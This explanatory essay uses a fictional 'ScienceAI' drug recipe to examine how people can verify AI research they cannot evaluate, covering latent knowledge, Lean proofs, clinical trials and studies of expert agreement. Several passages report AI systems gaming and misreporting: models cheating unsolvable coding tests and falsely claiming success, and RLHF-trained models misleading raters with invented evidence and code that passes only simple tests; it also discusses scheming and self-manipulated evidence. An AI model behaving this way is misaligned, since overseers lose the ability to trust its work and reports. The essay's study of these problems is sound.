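# Verifying AI research recommendations that human experts cannot evaluate

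## What does it mean that experts cannot evaluate a recommendation?

AI systems now make research recommendations, meaning proposals that people could act on, such as proofs, drug candidates, plans for experiments and assessments of whether another AI system is safe to use. Usually an expert in the field can tell whether a recommendation is sound by examining it. Verification becomes a problem when no expert can do this and the people responsible still have to decide whether to act.

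Suppose an AI system called ScienceAI writes excellent research papers, and someone asks it how to cure cancer. It produces a paper that gives a recipe for a preventive drug and recommends that everyone take it. Experts who read the recipe cannot tell what the drug would do. It might prevent cancer or kill the people who take it, or a step in its manufacture might release something that harms other people. ScienceAI may have worked out which of these is true while writing the recipe. If so, it has latent knowledge, which is information that a model uses internally but does not state in its output, and that its questioners cannot observe. Researchers call the problem of getting a capable system to report such information honestly "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

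ScienceAI is fictional, but AI systems already do much of the work of research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. People still chose the priorities and judged the results, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

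The same month, Anthropic published a comparable figure, saying that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. The share had been under 1 percent in February. To "lead" means to do most of a task from a high-level instruction while humans supervise, and Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude grader assign the level of automation. The 26 percent figure is therefore partly a product of AI research, and readers have to decide how far to trust it.

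The outside evaluation group METR studied Anthropic from the inside, and its estimate is consistent with this. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

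### Four situations

Experts can be unable to evaluate a recommendation in several ways, and what they can do about it depends on which one they face.

Sometimes experts can check the work if they put in the effort. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie the same distance apart. External mathematicians reviewed the result, according to the company's account in Shein (2026), *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Nobody had found the argument in eighty years, but a competent reader can follow the steps of a proof that he or she could not have devised. For a later batch of results, the company also used a machine check. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's system generated the arguments, and staff helped to write them up and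 translate them into Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. People then only need to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

In other cases experts can judge a recommendation only by its results. Sandle (2026), in *AI-designed antiviral compounds pass first laboratory test and aid patient safety*, describes compounds from an AI-led search that inhibit a human enzyme which viruses exploit. A laboratory can establish that they inhibit the enzyme, but no chemist can tell from a compound's structure whether it will help patients without harming them, which is why clinical trials exist. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the US regulator's figures for drugs in general: about 70 percent move on from Phase 1, 33 percent from Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent from Phase 3. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get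 through all three phases. Experts thought all hundred were worth trying, and although some drop out for commercial reasons, most drop out because of problems the experts did not foresee. Medicine has therefore long worked without being able to evaluate its proposals by inspection. AI-discovered drugs face the same trials. By October 2026 none had full approval in the United States, and at least two candidates had already failed.

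Sometimes experts can check the parts of a piece of work but not the whole. Kosmos is an AI system that analyses data, reads the literature and writes up discoveries. *Kosmos* (2025) assessed the system by having evaluators judge individual claims from its reports. Evaluators tried to reproduce claims about data with an independent analysis, and looked for papers that supported or refuted claims about the literature. They judged whether interpretations were scientifically accurate using only the context in the report, without running new analyses. Even if every claim passed, the overall conclusion could still be wrong, for instance because the system had examined the wrong data.

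*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a sharper example. Ten AI-written papers each offer evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Each paper is sound on its own terms, but all ten rest on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the 's chance of scheming starts at 50 percent, and each paper is twice as likely to come out favourably if the system is safe. If the papers were independent, ten favourable results would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1 percent. But if, with the papers in hand, there is still a one-in-ten chance that the shared theory is false and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is 0.1 × 50 percent plus 0.9 × 0.1 percent, or about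 5 percent. The risk is then about fifty times higher, even though no reviewer of any single paper would have found a mistake.

Recommendations are hardest to evaluate when there is no way to check them before acting. Bowkis and colleagues discuss the overall safety assessment of a new AI system, which its developers use to decide whether to deploy it. The developers cannot safely test the system where it could do serious damage, so they measure stand-ins, such as its behaviour in staged tests or signals from inside the network. They then judge how much these reveal about how it will behave in real use. If they judge wrongly, they may find out only after deployment.

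ScienceAI's drug is partly like the medicines and partly like the safety assessment. A small trial would reveal whether the drug quickly poisons people, but it would take decades to reveal harm that appears after thirty years. And if the danger lies in a manufacturing step, making the first batch for the trial would mean carrying out that step before anyone had checked that it was safe.

### Why approval does not show correctness

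Developers train their models to give answers that people judge to be good. This gives only weak reason to hope that training has already solved the problem, because the training depends on people being able to judge the answers.

A language model first learns to predict text, which leaves it able to continue a document but not especially useful to someone with a question. Developers then train it on human approval. People compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model learns from these marks to predict which answers people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model in a great many small steps, each of which makes high-scoring answers a little more likely. The procedure contains no separate measure of whether an answer is correct. Correctness comes in only through the raters, so it comes in only as far as they can recognise it. (Where a program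 can check the work, as with code that has to pass tests, developers can train on that check instead.)

Bowkis and colleagues sort research tasks by how well experts can evaluate the results. Crisp tasks, such as checking a proof, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though people may still do them well. For example, everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, even though nobody can specify exactly what makes it one. The problem is hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a set of experiments implies about a system's future behaviour.

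On tasks like these, training makes human review less informative, because it removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an untrained system makes a hundred mistakes and raters would notice eighty. Answers containing those eighty score badly, so training removes them. The other twenty go unpenalised and stay. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the raters would have caught four in five mistakes before training but catches none of those that remain, so a clean review is now little evidence that the work is correct. Real training is messier than this, but the surviving errors still concentrate among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, which is what Bowkis and colleagues mean by optimisation pressure.

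They also cite figures for errors that developers did catch. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Both models date from the first half of 2026 and stronger ones have since replaced them, but the reason developers could count these failures still matters. They knew beforehand that no honest solution existed, and nobody has comparable knowledge about ScienceAI's recipe.

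A fair objection is that human science has the same weakness and has done well anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, on thin evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 then led physicists to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing has often rescued science from poor judgement, but argue that it does so only where people can fail and try again, which a developer deploying a dangerous system may not be able to do.

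Researchers disagree about how much research is beyond the reach of such correction. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues. He thinks people have a strong record of evaluating work they can check against experiments or formal proof, and he counts much AI safety research as work of this kind. He expects serious trouble mainly with what he calls conceptual research, where evaluators can do little except think about the work. Bowkis and colleagues find the same trouble in experimental research, because somebody must still decide what the experiments mean when taken together. They seem right on this point, since the ten papers that share one assumption could all report flawless experiments.

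### Evaluating the output and evaluating the process

Carlsmith also distinguishes two kinds of checks. Suppose someone wants to know whether a string theory textbook by a group of professors is accurate. They could read the book and try to follow the physics, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation. They could also ask about the professors' reputation and the book's peer review, which is process-focused evaluation. A reader who knows no physics can do only the second, but it is often good enough.

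Most real judgements assess both a claim and its source. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is also judging Bob, by assuming he could not invent so much consistent detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same story would prove very little. Likewise, the coherence of ScienceAI's paper would be strong evidence for its conclusion if a graduate student had written it, but it is weaker evidence from a system that can write a coherent paper for almost any conclusion.

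The same reasoning explains why colleagues can review one another's work fairly lightly. A manager's code review may catch innocent bugs but miss bugs an employee has deliberately hidden. The review is still adequate if the manager has separate grounds for thinking the employee is not hiding any. Carlsmith observes that people often have such grounds with human researchers, but that similar grounds may be harder to get with AI systems.

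Outsiders sometimes cannot see the output at all. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers cannot re-examine that evidence, so they can only ask what access METR had, whether it was free to disclose the redactions (it was) and how accurate its past assessments have been.

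Checks on the output include expert review, testing, and scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. An AI assistant might split a long argument into small pieces, or two systems might debate its weak points in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that such help can extend human judgment without limit. He suggests that a large team of untrained crowd workers would struggle to evaluate new work in string theory, however small the pieces they were given, and that physicists might do no better with superhuman string theory.

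Checks on the process examine what kind of system produced the recommendation. People can look at the system's record. They can also train it on the easiest physics problems, test it on somewhat harder ones that they can still mark, and treat the result as evidence about problems too hard for anyone to mark. They can try to look inside the network. All of these checks become unreliable if the system is manipulating the evidence about itself, which is why Carlsmith puts so much weight on detecting such manipulation.

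People can also ask ScienceAI a clear question about its recommendation, such as "Would this drug kill the person who takes it?" ScienceAI may be the only one able to answer. But experts cannot verify its answer either, so how far that answer can be trusted depends entirely on the process that produced it.

### Honest answers and truthful answers

An answer to that question could be good because it is true, or because it reports what the system itself takes to be most likely, whether or not that is true. *Representation Engineering* (2023) calls the first property truthfulness and the second honesty.

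The two come apart in a sincere mistake. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a linesman wrongly signals that a footballer is offside, and the referee passes the call on in good faith. The referee is honest and the call is false. In a variant the linesmen are always right, but the referee has convinced himself that they have taken a bribe, ignores their correct report and disallows a good goal. He is honest again, and wrong again, this time through his own bad reasoning. ScienceAI could fail in either manner. It might sincerely report that the drug is harmless because a published measurement was wrong, or because its own model of the human liver was. (It could also give a true answer dishonestly, by calling the drug safe while taking it to be lethal and turning out to be mistaken about that.)

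People deciding about the drug want the truth, but developers can more reasonably hope to achieve complete honesty than complete truthfulness. *Truthful AI* (2021) points out that hardly anyone can make many statements without ever being wrong, so a "truthful" system can only be one that rarely states falsehoods, whereas complete honesty may be possible. A system that says nothing would meet both standards, so developers also have to ask for useful answers.

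Measuring a system's honesty requires some way of finding out what it takes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model factual questions without pressure to lie, checks that its answers to related questions agree, and treats the result as its belief. A model that then states something different under pressure counts as dishonest. This works well for a question like the capital of France. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that honesty becomes "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. That could happen with ScienceAI's drug. If training had turned the system into a human simulator, which answers as a human evaluator would, it would call the drug safe whenever the experts' best guess was that it was safe. It would do so with or without pressure and consistently across related questions,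 so this kind of test would pass it as honest.

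## Which recommendations can be tested without being understood?

People have to rely on ScienceAI's word about its drug only if they cannot test the drug, and they can sometimes test a recommendation without understanding it. Mathematicians now accept some proofs that nobody has followed from beginning to end, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. How much a test can show depends on what the recommendation claims and what could go wrong during the test.

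### Formal proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude for months. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, has deep consequences for how the prime numbers are spread. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper that a person could read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The communities around Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof a day later, before anyone could have read it.

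They could do this because a Lean proof has to contain every step, including those that an ordinary proof leaves for a trained reader to supply. Each step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, if one step establishes "if A, then B" and another establishes A, a rule allows B, and a program can confirm that the rule applies whatever A and B are about. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, checks the steps and rejects the whole proof if any of them fails. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code that a language model has written, as "untrusted search". The kernel checks a model's steps in the same way whether the model found them by insight or by guessing.

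A proof-checking kernel that works correctly rejects any purported proof of a false conclusion, however coherent it looks, so people can accept a proof that passes even if they have no reason to trust the system that wrote it.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much labour checking proofs by computer can save. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A German prize offered in 1908 drew 621 wrong proofs within a year. Andrew Wiles presented a serious proof in 1993. According to Anthropic, experts had been examining it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which Wiles needed about another year to repair. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents rewrote a later version of Wiles's argument in Lean in eleven days, producing about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem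 in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

Anthropic gave the code to Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a five-year project to formalise the same theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, so the company gave him access to a 96-core machine. Buzzard got the code through Lean without errors. He also ran a tool called comparator, which confirms that a proof proves the intended theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, reports that everything checked out. He added that mathematicians had learned essentially nothing about Fermat's theorem from the result, because he had already been 99.9 percent sure of the proof. Experts had studied Wiles's argument for thirty years. The Riemann proof had no such history, so confidence in it had to rest almost entirely on the machine checks.

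Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard had published four questions that people should ask about any such code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through them one by one:

- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Alpöge used the statement in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
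- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
- Is the proof valid? Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

Others repeated the checks on their own machines. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded that nanoda, an independently written kernel, checked the exported proof in under half an hour. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists each check with its result. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also printed the assumptions behind the proof. This matters because a Lean author can add a false axiom or leave a placeholder where a step should be, as the Lean community's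 *Did you prove it?* warns. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports only Lean's three standard axioms.

Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the argument for human readers, with help from AI models. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but do not yet have a readable account of why.

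### What people must still check in a formal proof

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement says what its author meant. Buzzard gives the example of someone who types Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean and forgets that Lean counts zero as a natural number. The resulting statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but any attempt to prove it will fail. An error that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof may succeed and a hurried reader may mistake it for a proof of the real theorem.

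A Lean expert would notice the zero at once, but some statements take much longer to read. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks from which all finite symmetries are made. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. In other cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. This was true of around 38 of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, though OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. One of these papers announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary.

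Readers may also mistake a Lean proof for a certificate of the paper that comes with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compare OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with the Lean version and find that the two arguments do not correspond. An AI translator succeeds when Lean accepts its output, so it can replace a faulty step in the paper with a different one that works. The theorem is then proved, but a mathematician who reuses the written argument is relying on reasoning that no machine has checked.

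The kernel is a program, and AI systems have become good at finding flaws in programs. In July 2026 a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, got past both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. But two days later, De Moura (2026) reported in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that an AI-assisted search had found further mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda caught all of them.

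Independent checkers are therefore useful but can fail together, and Lean's developers have looked for something stronger. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. A version in another programming language guards against faults in the software that con-leche runs on. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner (2026), con-leche's main supervisor, adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Some doubt always remains, but less than mathematicians accept when they rely on a long paper that a few referees have read.

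ScienceAI cannot supply a proof of this kind for its drug. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, and nobody can write down assumptions about the human body that are known to be true and are complete enough to imply that the drug is safe. A formal proof might show that the drug is harmless in a mathematical model of the liver, but people would still need experiments to find out whether real livers behave like the model.

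### Experiments and clinical trials

A randomised trial can also test a drug without anyone knowing how the drug works. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to take either the drug or a placebo, so that, apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in the drug. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the drug is the cause.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has gone through such a trial. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a twelve-week trial in which 71 patients received either the drug or a placebo. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the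 17 on placebo. With groups this small, luck could account for much of the difference, and the trial's main aim was to look for harm.

Researchers can test a hypothesis much faster if they already have the answer. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a test of this kind on a Google system that proposes hypotheses. Microbiologists at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of DNA come to appear in many different species of bacteria, but had not yet published the result. They gave the system the same question, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses tails from different viruses. This is good evidence about that hypothesis, but ScienceAI's drug can't be tested this way because nobody already has the answer.

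Rare harms are harder to rule out. Suppose that 3,000 people take ScienceAI's drug and none of them suffers liver failure. If the drug causes liver failure at a rate p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would give a result this clean less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n,

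because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. With 3,000 people the upper bound is 1 in 1,000. If 8 billion people then took the drug, a perfectly clean trial would leave room for 8 million cases of liver failure. The real number could be zero. If half of the 3,000 had taken a placebo, only 1,500 would count and the bound would be 16 million.

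Doubling the size of a trial halves the bound. To lower it to 8,000 cases worldwide, 3 million people would have to take the drug without any cases. No company would start with a trial of that size, but health authorities could expand the drug's use in stages and watch for harm at each stage.

The rule of three works for harms that hardly ever happen without the drug. Heart attacks do happen without it, so researchers have to compare how often they occur in the drug and placebo groups. Suppose that 1 percent of people on placebo have a heart attack during the trial and that the drug causes one more per 1,000, which would again mean 8 million people harmed if everyone took it. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 160,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

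Even a huge trial misses harms that appear after it ends. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, studied eight young women with a very rare cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken the hormone during pregnancy, compared with none of the 32 mothers in a control group. The harm took more than a decade to appear, and it fell on people who never chose to take the drug. Researchers who followed only the mothers would have missed it, however long they continued. ScienceAI's drug might likewise harm its users' children, or people who live near the factory. Its benefit would also be slow to establish, since most cancers take years to develop.

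A trial also depends on people being able to safely make the drug and give it to a few volunteers. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They could not find out by trying, so they used their understanding of the physics to calculate that any such reaction would lose energy faster than it released it, and went ahead. Chemists cannot make a comparable calculation for a step in ScienceAI's recipe that no expert understands. They could try the step with a few micrograms in a sealed laboratory, but whether that is safe depends on what the step releases, which is what they are trying to find out. Computer proofs have a much milder version of this problem. Buzzard put Anthropic's code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files. There may be no equally well-understood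 precaution for an unknown chemical.

### Three kinds of research

Proofs and trials are among the easier kinds of research to check. Carlsmith, who divides research by how people evaluate it, uses "number-go-up" for work where they only need to check whether a measurement improved. For example, Lean's developers measured con-leche's speed by running it on all of Mathlib, and found that it executed 31 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel. Much of the work on making AI systems more capable is of this kind. But a measurement can improve even when the thing people care about does not.

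Evaluating "normal science" takes more judgement, because people have to ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what new predictions it makes. Carlsmith puts biology and physics in this group, and mathematics too, because its methods of evaluation are strong and well established. He worries most about the remaining group, conceptual research, and his main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

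ScienceAI's recommendation contains all three. Researchers can measure whether the drug lowers some marker in the blood. Whether it prevents cancer is a question of normal science. But whether everyone should take it now, given what it might do in thirty years, is closer to futurism, because the people deciding will not have the data. The same is true of research concluding that an AI system is safe. If the drug does well on the blood marker and in a two-year trial, people may feel they have tested the whole recommendation, when they have tested only the easy parts.

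Carlsmith proposes having AI systems do a great deal of checkable research first, including experiments on evaluation methods, and using the results to judge conceptual work better. This would help with the drug if, for instance, the research produced a reliable way to predict slow harms from quick measurements. Researchers would still have to validate that method on old drugs, whose harms have had decades to appear, and those drugs may not resemble the new one.

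### Is checking easier than producing?

People disagree more broadly about whether they can generally check work that they could not have produced. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, gives the most pessimistic answer in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that if an advanced AI's output is powerful enough to save the world from other dangerous AI, humans cannot check it before they use it. Such a plan would be valuable because the AI knew something about its results that people did not, so people could not work out all the results from their own knowledge. If they could foresee every effect of a system's proposal, Yudkowsky argues, the system would have to be much weaker than humans in that field.

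Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He considers the claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. His main reason is practical experience, which he thinks shows that verifying a good idea is much easier than coming up with one in almost every field of research and development.

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, doubts that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) gives a counterexample from computer science. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. His 2022 essay on air conditioner ratings argues that people overlook problems they do not know to look for. Buyers rate single-hose portable models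 highly because they feel cold air coming out, but they do not notice that the machine blows indoor air out of the window and so draws warm air into the rest of the house. Christiano disputed how much this matters in practice.

If Yudkowsky's argument is meant to cover everything an AI system might produce, the Riemann proof counts against it, because people checked the proof in a day even though they cannot follow it. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he was writing about plans with effects in the world, and that a proof has hardly any effects to foresee. ScienceAI's drug has many, but people can test for some effects that they cannot foresee, and a trial would probably catch any harm that was quick and common. His argument is strongest for the harms a trial cannot rule out, which could include millions of deaths if the drug is meant for all of humanity.

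Christiano's claim fits the proof very well, since Alpöge and Claude needed months to find it and a kernel could check it in half an hour. For the drug, it depends on what "easier" means. Checking takes less skill, because a doctor who could never have designed the drug can still run a trial of it, but it takes far more time. ScienceAI might write the recipe in an afternoon, while a trial would have to run for thirty years to detect harms that take that long to appear.

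Wentworth's counterexample helps explain why the two cases differ. It is hard to tell whether a stranger's program will stop, but the stranger could have written it so that this was obvious, or supplied a proof. Alpöge did something similar. If he had released only the 250,000 pages of prose, experts might have argued about them for decades. So how easy work is to check depends partly on what people demand from its producer.

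Nobody knows how to write a drug recipe so that a program could confirm that the drug is harmless. But people could ask ScienceAI for a drug that is easier to test, such as one that closely resembles existing medicines, involves no unfamiliar manufacturing steps and is meant only for people at high risk of cancer. Even if a trial of 3,000 people found no harm, the drug could still cause 1,000 cases of a rare harm if a million people took it, compared with 8 million cases if 8 billion did.

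## How well do experts judge AI research, and what do they miss?

Tests can answer only some of the questions about ScienceAI's drug. For the rest, decision-makers will ask experts to read the research and say whether they believe it. Experts can approve mistaken work or reject correct work. Researchers have begun to measure how often they make these errors, mostly on AI research about AI, because experiments in that field are fairly quick and cheap.

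### How often experts agree

If experts can tell good research from bad, they should mostly agree about which is which. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* with proposals for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

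Before discussing the proposals, two researchers agreed on which of two was better 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 49 percent of the time. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68 percent, only when a researcher had both discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons. In the rest, agreement was not detectably better than chance.

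Low agreement sounds worse than it is. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each expert picks it with probability a, and that the experts' mistakes are unrelated. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

If experts make mistakes independently, agreement of 53 percent corresponds to experts who are right about 62 percent of the time, and agreement of 68 percent to experts who are right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are related, agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy. Toxicologists who had all learned the same wrong theory of the liver would agree about ScienceAI's drug every time, even when they were wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals in *TASTE* to see which were worth doing.

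Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the reasons for disagreement. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time would probably fix these problems. In 23 percent the researchers made different predictions, for instance about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and only an experiment could show who was right. In another 21 percent they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, a disagreement that experiments would not settle.

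The researchers in *TASTE* spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes talking for every fifteen proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time. Experts with a whole day might agree with each other more.

Baig and colleagues limited their final benchmark to clear cases, 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. The best AI model they tried, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and no other model did reliably better than chance. In November, Wang (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way,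 so the ranking of the models means little. The newer models are far better at mathematics and programming, but they have not obviously improved at judging research proposals.

Some of the models' errors came from favouring proposals that closely answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

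An AI reviewer's judgement also depends on the wording of its prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had models judge proposals for machine-learning research. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, recognised as unsound only 5 percent of the proposals that experts considered unsound. With a prompt that asked for harsher judgement, it recognised 56 percent, but it no longer recognised a quarter of the sound proposals as sound. If an AI reviewer of this kind approved ScienceAI's paper, people would need to know the wording of its prompt.

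### What experts miss when there is a right answer

Testing whether experts are right, rather than whether they agree, requires questions whose answers can be established. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 of the final answers right. Graders at first marked several of these wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model had found.

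Physicists could correct those solutions because they could redo the calculations. If ScienceAI's assessment of its drug contradicted every toxicologist's, the toxicologists would have no calculation to check. They might reject a drug that works and never learn of the mistake, because nobody would take it.

Experts can also be too easily convinced, and training models on human approval can make this worse. The best-known evidence is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compared answers from the same language models before and after such training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models answered questions about a long passage or wrote short programs, and people had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Training hardly improved the models' performance on the tasks, but it made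 people more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

Training had changed the wrong answers in ways that explain this. On the reading questions, the trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. On the programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tended to try but failed on other inputs. These models are now old, and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the figures may not apply to a toxicologist who spends a month on ScienceAI's paper. But unlike most later studies, the experiment isolates the effect of training.

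Reviewers who have already spent months on a question have a large advantage in judging AI research on it. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used such reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers by human teams, then asked each team to grade the agents' work on its question. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of an article from *Nature*'s publisher, gives the details. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 worth of computing for each question. One task was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to design a fault detector for a kind of neural network.

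The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote a plausible review of earlier work and noticed when they had made things up. But the authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents settled on a hypothesis too early, and when a method failed, they did not go back and try another. They narrowed their conclusions until little remained, and their own simulated peer review was too lenient to stop them. They also left much of their time and computing power unused.

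Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But ordinary reviewers have been easier to satisfy. The Japanese company Sakana AI had submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Kirgis, argues that this kind of review measures quality unreliably, especially for AI research. Only ordinary reviewers would judge ScienceAI's drug, since no human team has already worked on the recipe.

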